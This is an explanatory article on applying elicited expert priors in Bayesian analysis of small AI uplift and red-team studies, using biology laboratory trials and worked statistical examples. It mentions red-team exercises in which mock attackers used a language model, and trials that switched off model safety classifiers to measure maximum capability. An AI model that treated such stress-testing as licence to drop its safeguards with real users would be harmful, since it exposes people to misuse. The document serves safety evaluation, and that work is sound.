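# Using elicited expert priors in Bayesian analysis of small AI uplift and red-team studies

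## Small uplift and red-team studies, and what a prior adds

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated baseline such as internet access alone. AI companies and governments often measure it for dangerous tasks, such as the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, because a large uplift for novices would be a reason to withhold a model or strengthen its safeguards. Many of these studies have only about ten participants, or have 150 but see only a handful succeed, so the results can be consistent with the AI system either hindering people or multiplying their chances of success. Bayesian statistics can supplement such limited data with expert judgment. Experts describe beforehand how large they think the effect is, as a probability distribution called a prior, and an analyst then updates it using the data. Medical researchers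 have done this with small trials, but in public research on AI uplift it remains a proposal.

### Measuring uplift

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which uses the AI system, or a control arm, which attempts the same task with the baseline tools. If participants chose their own arm, those who chose AI might already be more skilled or more motivated, and researchers could mistake that advantage for an effect of the AI. Despite the name, uplift can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 guidelines, prefers "treatment effect" as the main label because "uplift" presupposes improvement.

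A red-team study is an exercise in which people play an adversary, or probe a system for dangerous behaviour, and researchers count or grade the results. Without a comparison group, such an exercise can reveal that a failure is possible but not how much difference the AI made. Some red-team studies do include one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe an exercise by the RAND Corporation that randomly gave some teams of mock attackers a language model and left others with the internet alone. (CBRN is short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

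An effect size expresses uplift as a single number, and there are several kinds. Suppose that 8 of 20 people succeed at a task with AI and 4 of another 20 succeed without it. The risk difference is 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is 40% divided by 20%, or 2. (In epidemiology, "risk" means the probability of an outcome, good or bad.) Odds are successes divided by failures, so they are 8/12, or 0.67, with AI and 4/16, or 0.25, without. The odds ratio is 8/12 divided by 4/16, or 2.67, and its natural logarithm, 0.98, is the log odds ratio.

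The log odds ratio is the least intuitive of these but the most convenient for calculation. Zero means no effect, swapping the two arms only flips the sign, and the scale has no upper or lower limit, so a bell curve on it never includes impossible values. Its drawback is that the same value can describe very different practical changes. An odds ratio of 2.67 raises a 20% chance of success to 40%, but a 1% chance only to 2.6%.

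Bayesian analysis uses a probability distribution to describe how confident a person is in each possible value of the true effect size. The prior is that distribution before the data arrive, and an elicited prior is one built from experts' judgments. The likelihood is how probable the observed data are under each possible effect size. Eight successes against four, for example, would be unsurprising if the true odds ratio were 2 or 3, and very surprising if it were 50. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every possible effect size and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution after the data. When data are plentiful, the likelihood is concentrated on a narrow range of effect sizes, and people with different priors reach similar posteriors. With only ten participants, the likelihood is spread over a wide range, so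 the posterior still depends heavily on the prior.

### Why so many of the studies are small

Money is part of the reason, though perhaps not the largest part. In a trial by the organisation Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. METR says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and keep the operation running. The setting is also a constraint. Gupta and colleagues list the trial's site as a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which few organisations can open to beginners.

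Recruitment also limits these studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies, in fields from biosecurity to software engineering. Researchers who study misuse cannot enrol real attackers, so they instead recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. Even where suitable people exist, their time may be too expensive. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because hiring practising lawyers would have exceeded the budget.

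The AI system may also change during a study. METR counted four new frontier models that appeared while the Active Site trial was under way. A provider can also alter a model without changing its name. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. A three-month trial could therefore mix two different treatments without the researchers knowing. This makes recruiting for longer a poor way to enlarge a small sample, since a longer trial spans more updates. Repeating the study on the next model would require new participants, unlike rerunning an automated benchmark. Participants in the control arm may also secretly use AI, which narrows the contrast between the arms and reduces how much information each participant contributes.

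The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, collected attack plans from 527 people, but they divided the participants among four weapon domains and three experimental conditions, which left groups of 35 to 49. CBRN uplift studies are often small. Of the eleven from 2023 to 2026 in Gupta and colleagues' table, seven had at most about 30 participants or teams.

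### What a conventional trial would need

Nearly all of these samples are too small by the standards of the 2026 guidelines. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. Under that rule, researchers would claim an effect only if a result at least as extreme would occur less than once in 200 trials of an AI system that made no difference. The level is strict because early studies set precedents and because analysts in a young field have many ways to cut the data until something looks significant. When no good earlier estimates exist, the guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average score in the treatment arm is higher than the control average by about a third of the typical spread between participants.

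The number of people this requires follows from a standard approximation for two equal arms:

n per arm = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, z₁ is 2.81 for a two-sided test at the 0.005 level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With d at 0.35, the formula gives 2 × 3.65² / 0.1225, or about 217 people per arm. The requirement rises to 296 per arm for an effect of 0.3 and falls to about 166 for 0.4. At the usual 0.05 level, an effect of 0.35 would require 128 per arm.

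A two-arm study of the median size in the practitioner interviews would have 55 people per arm, a quarter of the requirement. Even the Amazon study falls short within each domain. Its comparison of plans written from scratch set 35 to 49 people with the model against 85 to 92 without it, and at the 0.005 level a comparison of that size has 80% power only for effects of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. (Gupta and colleagues used a 5% level with a correction for multiple tests.)

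Low power also leads researchers to overestimate the effects they do find. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a trial with 30 people per condition, which has less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. The few such trials that detect the effect will overstate it substantially, because only an estimate inflated by chance is large enough to count as a detection.

A study with five people per arm cannot reach the 0.005 significance level. Even if all five participants with AI succeeded and all five without it failed, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a two-sided p-value of 0.008.

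### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a study of this size. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government research centre, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, and randomly assigned five to each arm. The control arm could use the internet, and the treatment arm could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The task, which is harmless and routine for biologists, was to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. It took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before. Participants worked separately, under observation, and could make two attempts. Mass spectrometry then showed whether they had produced proinsulin.

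Four of the five control participants and all five ChatGPT users passed the first day. Most failures came on the second day, when only one of the four remaining control participants passed, compared with three of the five ChatGPT users. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. The effect sizes below follow from the counts and percentages that Romero-Severson and colleagues reported.

| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio |
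|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.79 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.98 |
| Product confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.81 |

One participant in each arm finished the three days but had no detectable proinsulin, hence the lower counts in the last row. (The paper's text credits the control arm with one extra success at the second attempt. Its participant-by-participant table lists two, which is what the total of three requires.)

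The odds ratio of 6 for first-attempt success has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 100, using the usual approximation, which is crude with so few people. These results therefore fit both an AI system that cuts the odds of success by nearly two-thirds and one that multiplies them a hundredfold. The arms would have tied if one more control participant and one fewer AI user had finished. The choice of outcome matters about as much as the choice of model, with the odds ratio dropping from 6 in the first row of the table to 2.25 in the last. Staff also helped participants in both arms who got stuck, so the counts after the first attempt partly measure how well people do with some expert guidance.

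### Rich description or a stated belief

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot lacked the power to reach statistical significance. But they also argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation and because the outcome is too hard to measure. They would replace the test with a detailed description that includes many well-defined measurements along the protocol, a record of the mistakes people make, and close observation of how they use the AI. This description would carry the same weight as the success counts.

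The best evidence for this view comes from their own experience. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that handled voice and video, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Unlike a p-value, this observation points to a specific weakness in AI assistance and to a possible safeguard, since a developer could have a model refuse to give detailed instructions for certain laboratory equipment.

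As a rule of thumb for sample size, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the treatment arm about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of quitting, that means 100 people. They reason that the study should catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. The rule is loose because an event with a 1% chance has a 37% chance of never occurring among 100 people, and because the rule ignores the control arm.

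Their claim that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from an uplift study is the weaker part of their case. Gupta and colleagues describe a process built around such answers. They fixed thresholds in advance and found that a pre-release model crossed them in the radiological domain, after which the developers added safeguards and retested before wider deployment. Even without a formal threshold, readers of a trial draw conclusions about the size of the effect. METR reports that the Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Romero-Severson and colleagues make a similar judgment, without quantifying it, when they call their results "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring".

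The Bayesian reply is that people who must decide about a model will hold some belief about its uplift whether or not a study is large enough for a test. Stating that belief before the data arrive, in a form others can criticise, and then revising it by a known rule is better than adjusting it privately afterwards. This is compatible with careful description, and what observers learn about how people fail with AI could inform the next prior.

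A small calculation with the Los Alamos first-attempt results illustrates the revision. For simplicity, it considers only two possibilities. Either AI makes no difference and everyone has a 40% chance of finishing, or the chance is 20% without AI and 60% with it. The probability of exactly one success in five without AI and three in five with it is about 6% in the first case and 14% in the second, so the results multiply the odds in favour of uplift by about 2.4. An official who gave uplift a 10% chance beforehand should now give it about 21%, and a colleague who started at 50% should be at 70%.

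They still disagree, but they can see that nearly all of their disagreement predates the pilot, and how much the results from ten participants changed each of their views. They can also argue about the assumptions. If "no difference" meant that everyone had a 20% chance instead of 40%, the same results would multiply the odds by almost 7. So beliefs about how novices do without AI matter as well as beliefs about the AI.

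With data this thin, the result depends mostly on the prior, which may be wrong. That is a reason to examine where the prior comes from, because people making decisions from the study will rely on a prior even if it is left unstated.

### How far public studies have used elicited priors

No public study of AI uplift appears to have used an elicited prior in its analysis. Gupta and colleagues' table of eleven studies lists methods ranging from plain description to t-tests, rank tests and regression models, and no entry mentions expert priors. An unpublished example could exist, since practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected three of the 16 studies covered to stay private for proprietary or security reasons.

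The Active Site trial is the only explicitly Bayesian entry in the table. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the trial's team fitted Bayesian models after the fact to pool results across tasks. The priors were weakly informative, meaning broad distributions that rule out absurd values and carry no expert opinion.

Expert elicitation is more common in work on AI and cybercrime, but that work has no trial data with which to update the estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), seven experts estimated how a model's ability to solve hacking exercises would translate into uplift for criminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, to get inputs for a risk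 model. Both studies use the experts' estimates as their final evidence on uplift, whereas a Bayesian trial would use them as a prior.

Current advice on trials does not include specifying priors, though some of it comes close. None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* concerns prior distributions, but one is to state the expected direction and size of each effect before collecting data, which gives the centre of a prior but not its spread. Paskov and colleagues suggest combining uplift estimates with forecasting when the question changes faster than a study can answer it, and one of their interviewees favoured registering expectations in advance to help interpret the results.

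The Active Site trial came closest to the full method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers how biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, predicted the trial's results. The trial therefore had both forecasts and a Bayesian model, but the published analysis did not combine them.

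## What the experts are asked to judge

Experts' forecasts for the Active Site trial could not have gone into its Bayesian model unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of novices in each arm would complete the trial's three core tasks, which is a question about 153 particular people. A prior describes the true effect, the one researchers would see if they could run the same trial on an unlimited number of similar people. Having to guess which of these the analyst wants is one of several reasons an expert may give a careful answer to the wrong question.

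### True effects and observed results

An observed result combines the true effect with sampling noise, such as the luck of who lands in which arm. Suppose that an expert's belief about the true log odds ratio is a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that the trial's estimate has a sampling variance of s². A coherent forecast of the estimate then has the same mean but a larger variance:

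forecast variance = τ² + s²

The analyst can recover the variance of the prior by subtraction:

τ² = forecast variance − s²

In a trial with 20 people per arm, where about 8 succeed with AI and 4 without, the sampling variance of the log odds ratio is roughly the sum of one over each count of successes and failures, or 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.52. If an expert's forecast of the observed log odds ratio has a standard deviation of 0.9, its variance is 0.81. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0.29 as the variance of the prior for the true log odds ratio, which is a standard deviation of 0.54. If both are centred on an odds ratio of 2, the forecast's 95% range is 0.34 to 11.7 and the prior's is 0.70 to 5.7. An analyst who used the forecast as the prior would count the sampling noise twice and give the expert's opinion too little weight.

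The subtraction also works as a check. A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.6 has a variance of 0.36, which is less than the variance of the noise alone. An expert who gives such a forecast has probably described the true effect by mistake, or is overconfident, and the analyst should ask again.

The normal approximation fails when successes are rare, because the log odds ratio is not finite when an arm has no successes. The general relationship still holds, and *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) gives it as p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ, where y is the data and θ the parameter. The forecast averages the possible results over every effect size, weighted by the prior, so an analyst can simulate the trial under a candidate prior and adjust the prior until the simulated results match the expert's forecast. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues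 (2020) automate this kind of conversion in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, and argue that experts find observable outcomes much easier to judge than parameters.

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the weight of a star means something outside any statistical model, while many parameters in social science do not. A success rate is easier to interpret outside a model than a log odds ratio. One practical way to elicit it is to ask experts what percentage of people would succeed in a very large imaginary trial. If the true success rate is 10%, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points in an arm of 20 people but only 0.3 points in an arm of 10,000, so a forecast for the larger arm is practically a forecast of the true rate.

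### Baseline and effect together

If an expert predicts that AI will double novices' chance of success, the implied odds ratio depends on their chance without AI. Doubling from 5% to 10% is an odds ratio of 2.1, but doubling from 30% to 60% is an odds ratio of 3.5.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the planners of the Active Site trial assumed 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6% of the control arm did. Someone who shared the planners' view and then learned the real baseline could expect 28% in the AI arm by keeping the risk difference of 21.6 points, 17% by keeping the odds ratio of 2.9, or 14% by keeping the risk ratio of 2.1. The original assumption does not determine which of these is right. An expert therefore needs to give a joint prior, which covers the baseline, the effect and how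 the two are related.

The simplest joint prior treats the success rates in the two arms as unrelated, which is a bad assumption. *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers, 2019) quotes an example about English and Scottish cattle. If any infection rate is equally likely for either group, independently of the other, then someone who learns that 80% of English cows are infected must give an 80% probability that the Scottish rate is lower. Most people would expect the Scottish rate to be near 80% too. In a trial where 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, the same prior implies a 93% probability that AI helps, before anyone with AI has attempted the task.

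Gronau and colleagues use a model that links the arms:

log odds without AI = β − ψ/2

log odds with AI = β + ψ/2

Here β is the average of the two log odds and ψ is the log odds ratio. Separate normal priors on β and ψ make the two success rates rise and fall together, but the settings still need care. The default in their software gives both priors a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which centres the success rates on 50%. If the control rate is known to be 6.6%, this default implies a central odds ratio of 2.9 and an 88% probability of uplift, again without any data from the AI arm, which is hardly better than the cattle prior. Centring β on the log odds of a realistic success rate largely solves the problem, as does putting one prior on the control arm's log odds and a separate one on ψ.

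Medical researchers have asked experts to judge the baseline before the treatment effect. For a trial of 40 patients with a rare childhood disease, Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues asked 15 experts for the remission rate on the standard drug and then for the relative efficacy of the new one (*Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, 2015).

Irons and Cinelli (2023), in *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments*, object that odds ratios are too hard to understand for this purpose. They ask instead about the baseline, the chance that a treatment rescues someone who would otherwise have done badly, and the chance that it harms someone who would have been fine. Adapted to uplift, their formula becomes:

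success rate with AI = baseline × (1 − harm) + (1 − baseline) × help

With a baseline of 10%, an 8% chance of help and a 20% chance of harm, the success rate with AI is 8% plus 7.2%, or 15.2%. A laboratory scientist may well find these quantities easier to picture, since a confident but wrong instruction can ruin an experiment that was going well. But a trial measures only the two success rates. Many combinations of help and harm fit the same data, so even after a huge trial, the choice between them would depend on the prior.

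### Whether there is an effect at all

Experts may also differ in whether they assume that an effect exists. Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers (2017) addressed this in *Informed Bayesian T-Tests* when they consulted a social psychologist about the facial feedback hypothesis, which holds, for example, that people find cartoons funnier while a pen between their teeth forces them to smile. The researchers told the psychologist to assume that the effect was real, so that her answers would describe only its size. Her median was 0.35 standard deviations, and her 33rd and 66th percentiles were 0.25 and 0.45.

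Gronau and colleagues then applied the resulting prior to a replication with 110 participants, in which the smiling group found the cartoons slightly less funny. The data were 11.5 times as probable if there was no effect as under the expert's prior restricted to positive effects. How probable "no effect" is after seeing the data also depends on how probable it was before. Someone who gave it a 50% probability beforehand should now give it 92%, and someone who gave it 20% should now give it 74%. But an analyst who assumed there was an effect, without restricting its direction, would report a posterior median of +0.15. The same expert and data can therefore support "probably nothing" or "probably small and positive", depending on how the analyst uses the prior.

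A prior that covers both possibilities gives some probability to exactly zero and spreads the rest over other effect sizes. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that AI makes no difference, and that otherwise the log odds ratio is about 0.8. Centring the prior on 0.8 would overstate the expert's view, because the mean of the whole prior is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Adding a separate probability of no effect to a curve that already reflects the expert's doubts would err in the other direction, by counting those doubts twice.

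The software from *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* gives "no effect" a 50% probability by default, which is hard to justify for most uplift studies. Using a tool for weeks is unlikely to leave people's success rate exactly unchanged, and officials care more about whether uplift is large than whether it is exactly zero. A continuous prior with much of its probability near zero is usually a better fit. A separate probability for "no effect" makes sense when there is a specific reason access might do nothing, such as a model that refuses every relevant request.

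### Outcomes, people and models

A single trial can produce many estimates of an effect. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of the AI arm completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of the control arm, a risk ratio of 0.79. For growing cells in culture, one of those tasks, the rates were 68.8% and 55.3%, a ratio of 1.25. That ratio was 1.28 among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, which excludes the dropouts. A model that pooled the tasks estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. How accurate an expert's prediction of a 40% improvement looked would therefore depend on which outcome it was compared with.

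The right prior also depends on who the participants are and which version of the AI they use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that some studies train participants to use AI and that testing a model's maximum performance may require removing its safeguards. A prior for trained users of an unrestricted model does not fit untrained users of a public chatbot. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training and switched off the models' safety classifiers, yet 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. Participants also gained access to GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 in the trial's last weeks, so a prior for any single model would not fit either.

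Experts may picture a keen user when the prior concerns the average participant. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest starting with the effect when the treatment works as intended and then working down. If individual effects range from zero to that value, their average is about half of it. If half of the participants do not respond at all and the rest vary in this way, the average falls to a quarter. An expert who thinks AI adds 40 points to a diligent user's chance of success would then expect an average of 10 points. These fractions are rules of thumb, but the exercise also separates uncertainty about the average from variation between individuals. Someone can be nearly certain that the average is close to 10 points and still believe that individual effects vary enormously.

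### From the screen to the laboratory bench

The most tempting source for a prior on laboratory uplift is a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each in a single condition.

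Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a plain ratio of about 3.4.

If an analyst had used this odds ratio as the prior for the Active Site trial, where the control rate was 6.6%, they would have expected 23% of the AI arm, or about 17 of 77 people, to complete the core tasks. Even the bottom of the interval implies 12, but only four people completed them. Both studies offered mid-2025 systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain the difference.

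The nature of the tasks is a likelier explanation. On the benchmarks, AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so participants could do well by passing on a model's answer. In a laboratory, participants also had to carry out the work by hand, and both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Effects varied widely even among tasks done on a computer. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score was 5% without AI and 28% with it, but on a long virology design exercise it was 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI did not help on the design exercise because everyone had already received the key research paper. They say it is an open question whether their results transfer to physical laboratories.

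The screen-based result can still inform a prior if an expert separately judges how well it transfers to the laboratory. On the log odds scale, the result is 1.43 with a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the expert thinks the laboratory effect is 0.9 lower, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the prior has a mean of 0.53 (an odds ratio of 1.7) and a variance of 0.06 + 0.49, or 0.55. Nearly 90% of that variance comes from uncertainty about the transfer, so a larger screen-based study would barely narrow the prior.

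### Uplift and real-world risk

An expert who is worried about biological attacks may also substitute that worry for an estimate of uplift. The word "uplift" encourages this mistake. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that safety researchers use it with particular attention to risk, while research on human performance uses it for any measurable gain.

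Uplift and risk can move very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to imagine a new trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift about doubled the forecast risk. In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Neither survey's risk figures can serve as a prior on uplift, because risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack and whether they can get the materials. An expert can consistently expect little uplift and still think the risk is high. The Active Site trial left out obtaining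 materials and setting up a laboratory, and METR adds that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate effects in the real world.

### A question an expert could answer

For a repeat of the cell culture task, an analyst could ask:

> Imagine a trial that randomly assigns 20,000 adults to two equal groups. None has more than two weeks of hands-on experience in a biology laboratory, and all take the same four-hour introduction to AI tools. They then work alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group uses the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other uses the internet and one named AI model, in a fixed version with its safety classifiers off. Participants succeed if they grow human cells through three consecutive transfers to fresh dishes and meet the stated survival rate each time. Anyone who drops out counts as failing.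 (1) What percentage of the internet-only group will succeed? Give a middle value, a low value with a 5% chance the answer is below it, and a high value with a 5% chance the answer is above it. (2) If the answer to question 1 turns out to be 40%, what percentage of the AI group will succeed? Give the same three values, then repeat for 55% and 70%. Allow for the possibility that AI makes no difference or makes people less likely to succeed.

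Suppose the expert's middle values for the AI group are 50%, 65% and 78%. Each gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, so a single prior on the log odds ratio, centred near 0.41, would work across that range of baselines. If the last value were 72% instead, the odds ratio there would be only 1.1, and the analyst would need a prior in which the effect shrinks as the baseline rises.

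## Turning expert judgments into a prior distribution

Even when a question is carefully worded, the answers depend on which experts the analyst asks, what they have read, and whether they hear each other's views before giving a number. Elicitation protocols therefore set these conditions in advance. In most protocols, the analyst recruits experts, briefs them, gives them practice questions, collects their judgments in private, fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows them what the curve implies, and lets them discuss and revise. The protocols differ mainly in how they combine several experts' views into one prior, which can change the prior's width threefold.

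There is little evidence on which methods work best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found that almost every choice lacked empirical support. Its recommendations therefore rest mostly on reasoned judgment, along with a few experiments the team ran.

### Recruiting and preparing the experts

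A prior for laboratory uplift calls for several kinds of knowledge. People who have taught beginners to culture cells know where they fail, but few of them have also watched novices use a chatbot and seen how often they ignore it or follow it into a mistake. Bojke and colleagues recommend recruiting at least five experts who know the subject and hold a range of views. Statistical skill matters less because experts can be trained in it. They warn that experts who recommend one another may all think alike, and advise recording conflicts of interest. An employee of the company whose model is being tested would have such a conflict.

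Willing experts are scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists it approached. Those who accept such an invitation may worry more about AI misuse than those who decline, which would push a prior upwards. Skilled forecasters are another option, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, reports concerns about whether their skill would carry over to such technical and novel questions.

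The analyst then sends all the experts the same summary of the evidence, such as the results of the Los Alamos pilot and the Active Site trial, so that nobody gives an extreme estimate merely because they missed a paper. But a shared summary also makes the experts' errors more alike, which matters when the analyst combines their answers.

Before the real questions, experts can answer practice questions whose answers only the analyst knows. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth four times in ten can learn to widen them. Training may also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. Bojke and colleagues found some support for both benefits but consider the evidence weak. They also advise testing the real questions on a few people first, since incoherent answers may mean that a question needs rewriting.

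### Collecting private judgments

The experts first answer alone, so that the most senior or most talkative person cannot set the range for everyone else. In the quantile method, the analyst chooses probabilities, such as 5%, 50% and 95%, and for each one asks for the value that the truth has that chance of falling below. People who start from their best guess tend to stay near it and give ranges that are too narrow. One remedy is to ask for the bounds first, so for the cell culture question above, the analyst would collect the low and high values before the middle one.

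In the roulette method, also known as chips and bins, experts assign probabilities to fixed ranges of values. *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons’ Beliefs* describes a simple version, in which vets judged the difference in cure rates between treatments for footrot in sheep. Each vet received 20 coins, each worth 5% of probability, and stuck them to a sheet divided into bins five percentage points wide. A vet who put six coins in the bins above 20 points was assigning a 30% probability to a difference of more than 20 points. The coins form a histogram that an expert can rearrange without knowing any statistics.

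The layout of the bins may anchor experts' answers. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked people to predict the results of three studies and randomly varied the form of the question. Most variations hardly mattered, but people whose answer slider had wider bounds gave higher forecasts. Analysts can reduce this risk by asking experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before drawing the bins.

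Bojke and colleagues compared the quantile and roulette methods in an experiment. Participants learned about an invented medical problem from simulated data, so the researchers knew what distribution each participant should hold. The two methods were about equally accurate, and there was some preference for roulette. *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus* recommends four fixed intervals for people without much statistical training, because its respondents found them easier to understand than histograms. An analyst can reasonably choose the method the experts are most comfortable with.

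The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is designed more directly to reduce overconfidence. Experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then state how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds. They therefore don't have to find bounds that match exactly 90% confidence. The analyst must later convert the ranges to a common level of confidence.

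### Fitting a curve and showing it to the expert

Suppose an expert expects 20% of novices to succeed without AI. For the success rate of the AI group in a very large trial, the expert gives a middle value of 33%, a low value of 17% and a high value of 56%, with a 5% chance that the true rate is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. Compared with the 20% rate, these values correspond to an odds ratio of about 2, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 5. The analyst does this conversion because Bojke and colleagues advise against asking experts for ratios directly.

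On the log scale, the three odds ratios become −0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. The middle value lies halfway between the others, so a normal distribution fits well. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, which gives:

mean = ln 2 = 0.69

standard deviation = (ln 5 − ln 0.8) / (2 × 1.645) = 1.83 / 3.29 = 0.56

The analyst then shows the expert what the curve implies beyond their stated answers. This curve implies an 11% chance that AI lowers the success rate, a 23% chance that the odds ratio exceeds 3, and a 50% chance that it lies between 1.4 and 2.9. If any of these seem implausible, the expert can revise their answers.

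Under the IDEA protocol, the same bounds could produce a different curve. If the expert were only 70% confident in the range from 0.8 to 5, the analyst would divide by 2 × 1.036 instead, giving a standard deviation of 0.88.

Experts' answers are often lopsided. If an expert gave a median odds ratio of 2 and a range of 1 to 8, the best-fitting normal distribution (by least squares) would be centred at 2.5 instead of 2. The analyst should then use a skewed curve or ask whether the high value was a considered judgment. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents a package that makes it easy to try alternatives by fitting six families of curves to stated quantiles or counters placed in bins.

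### Discussion and revision

Experts who answer privately can't influence each other, but they also can't learn important things their colleagues know. The main protocols handle this trade-off differently.

In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, usually over two or three rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their estimates and reasons, so that the experts judge each argument without knowing the status of the person who made it.

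The IDEA protocol allows open discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* explains that the discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording, sharing evidence and encouraging critical thinking, and that the experts do not have to agree. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, superforecasters led the discussion.

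The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) seeks agreement among experts. After they give their judgments privately, a trained facilitator shows the group everyone's curves and leads a discussion of why they differ. The experts then settle on one distribution that a "Rational Independent Observer" might hold after hearing them all, which lets them agree on a group prior without giving up their own opinions. Drug developers have used SHELF to form such priors, and *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) stresses the importance of showing the curves as they change during the meeting. But SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop any one expert from dominating. Bojke and colleagues also warn that striving for consensus can erase real differences between experts.

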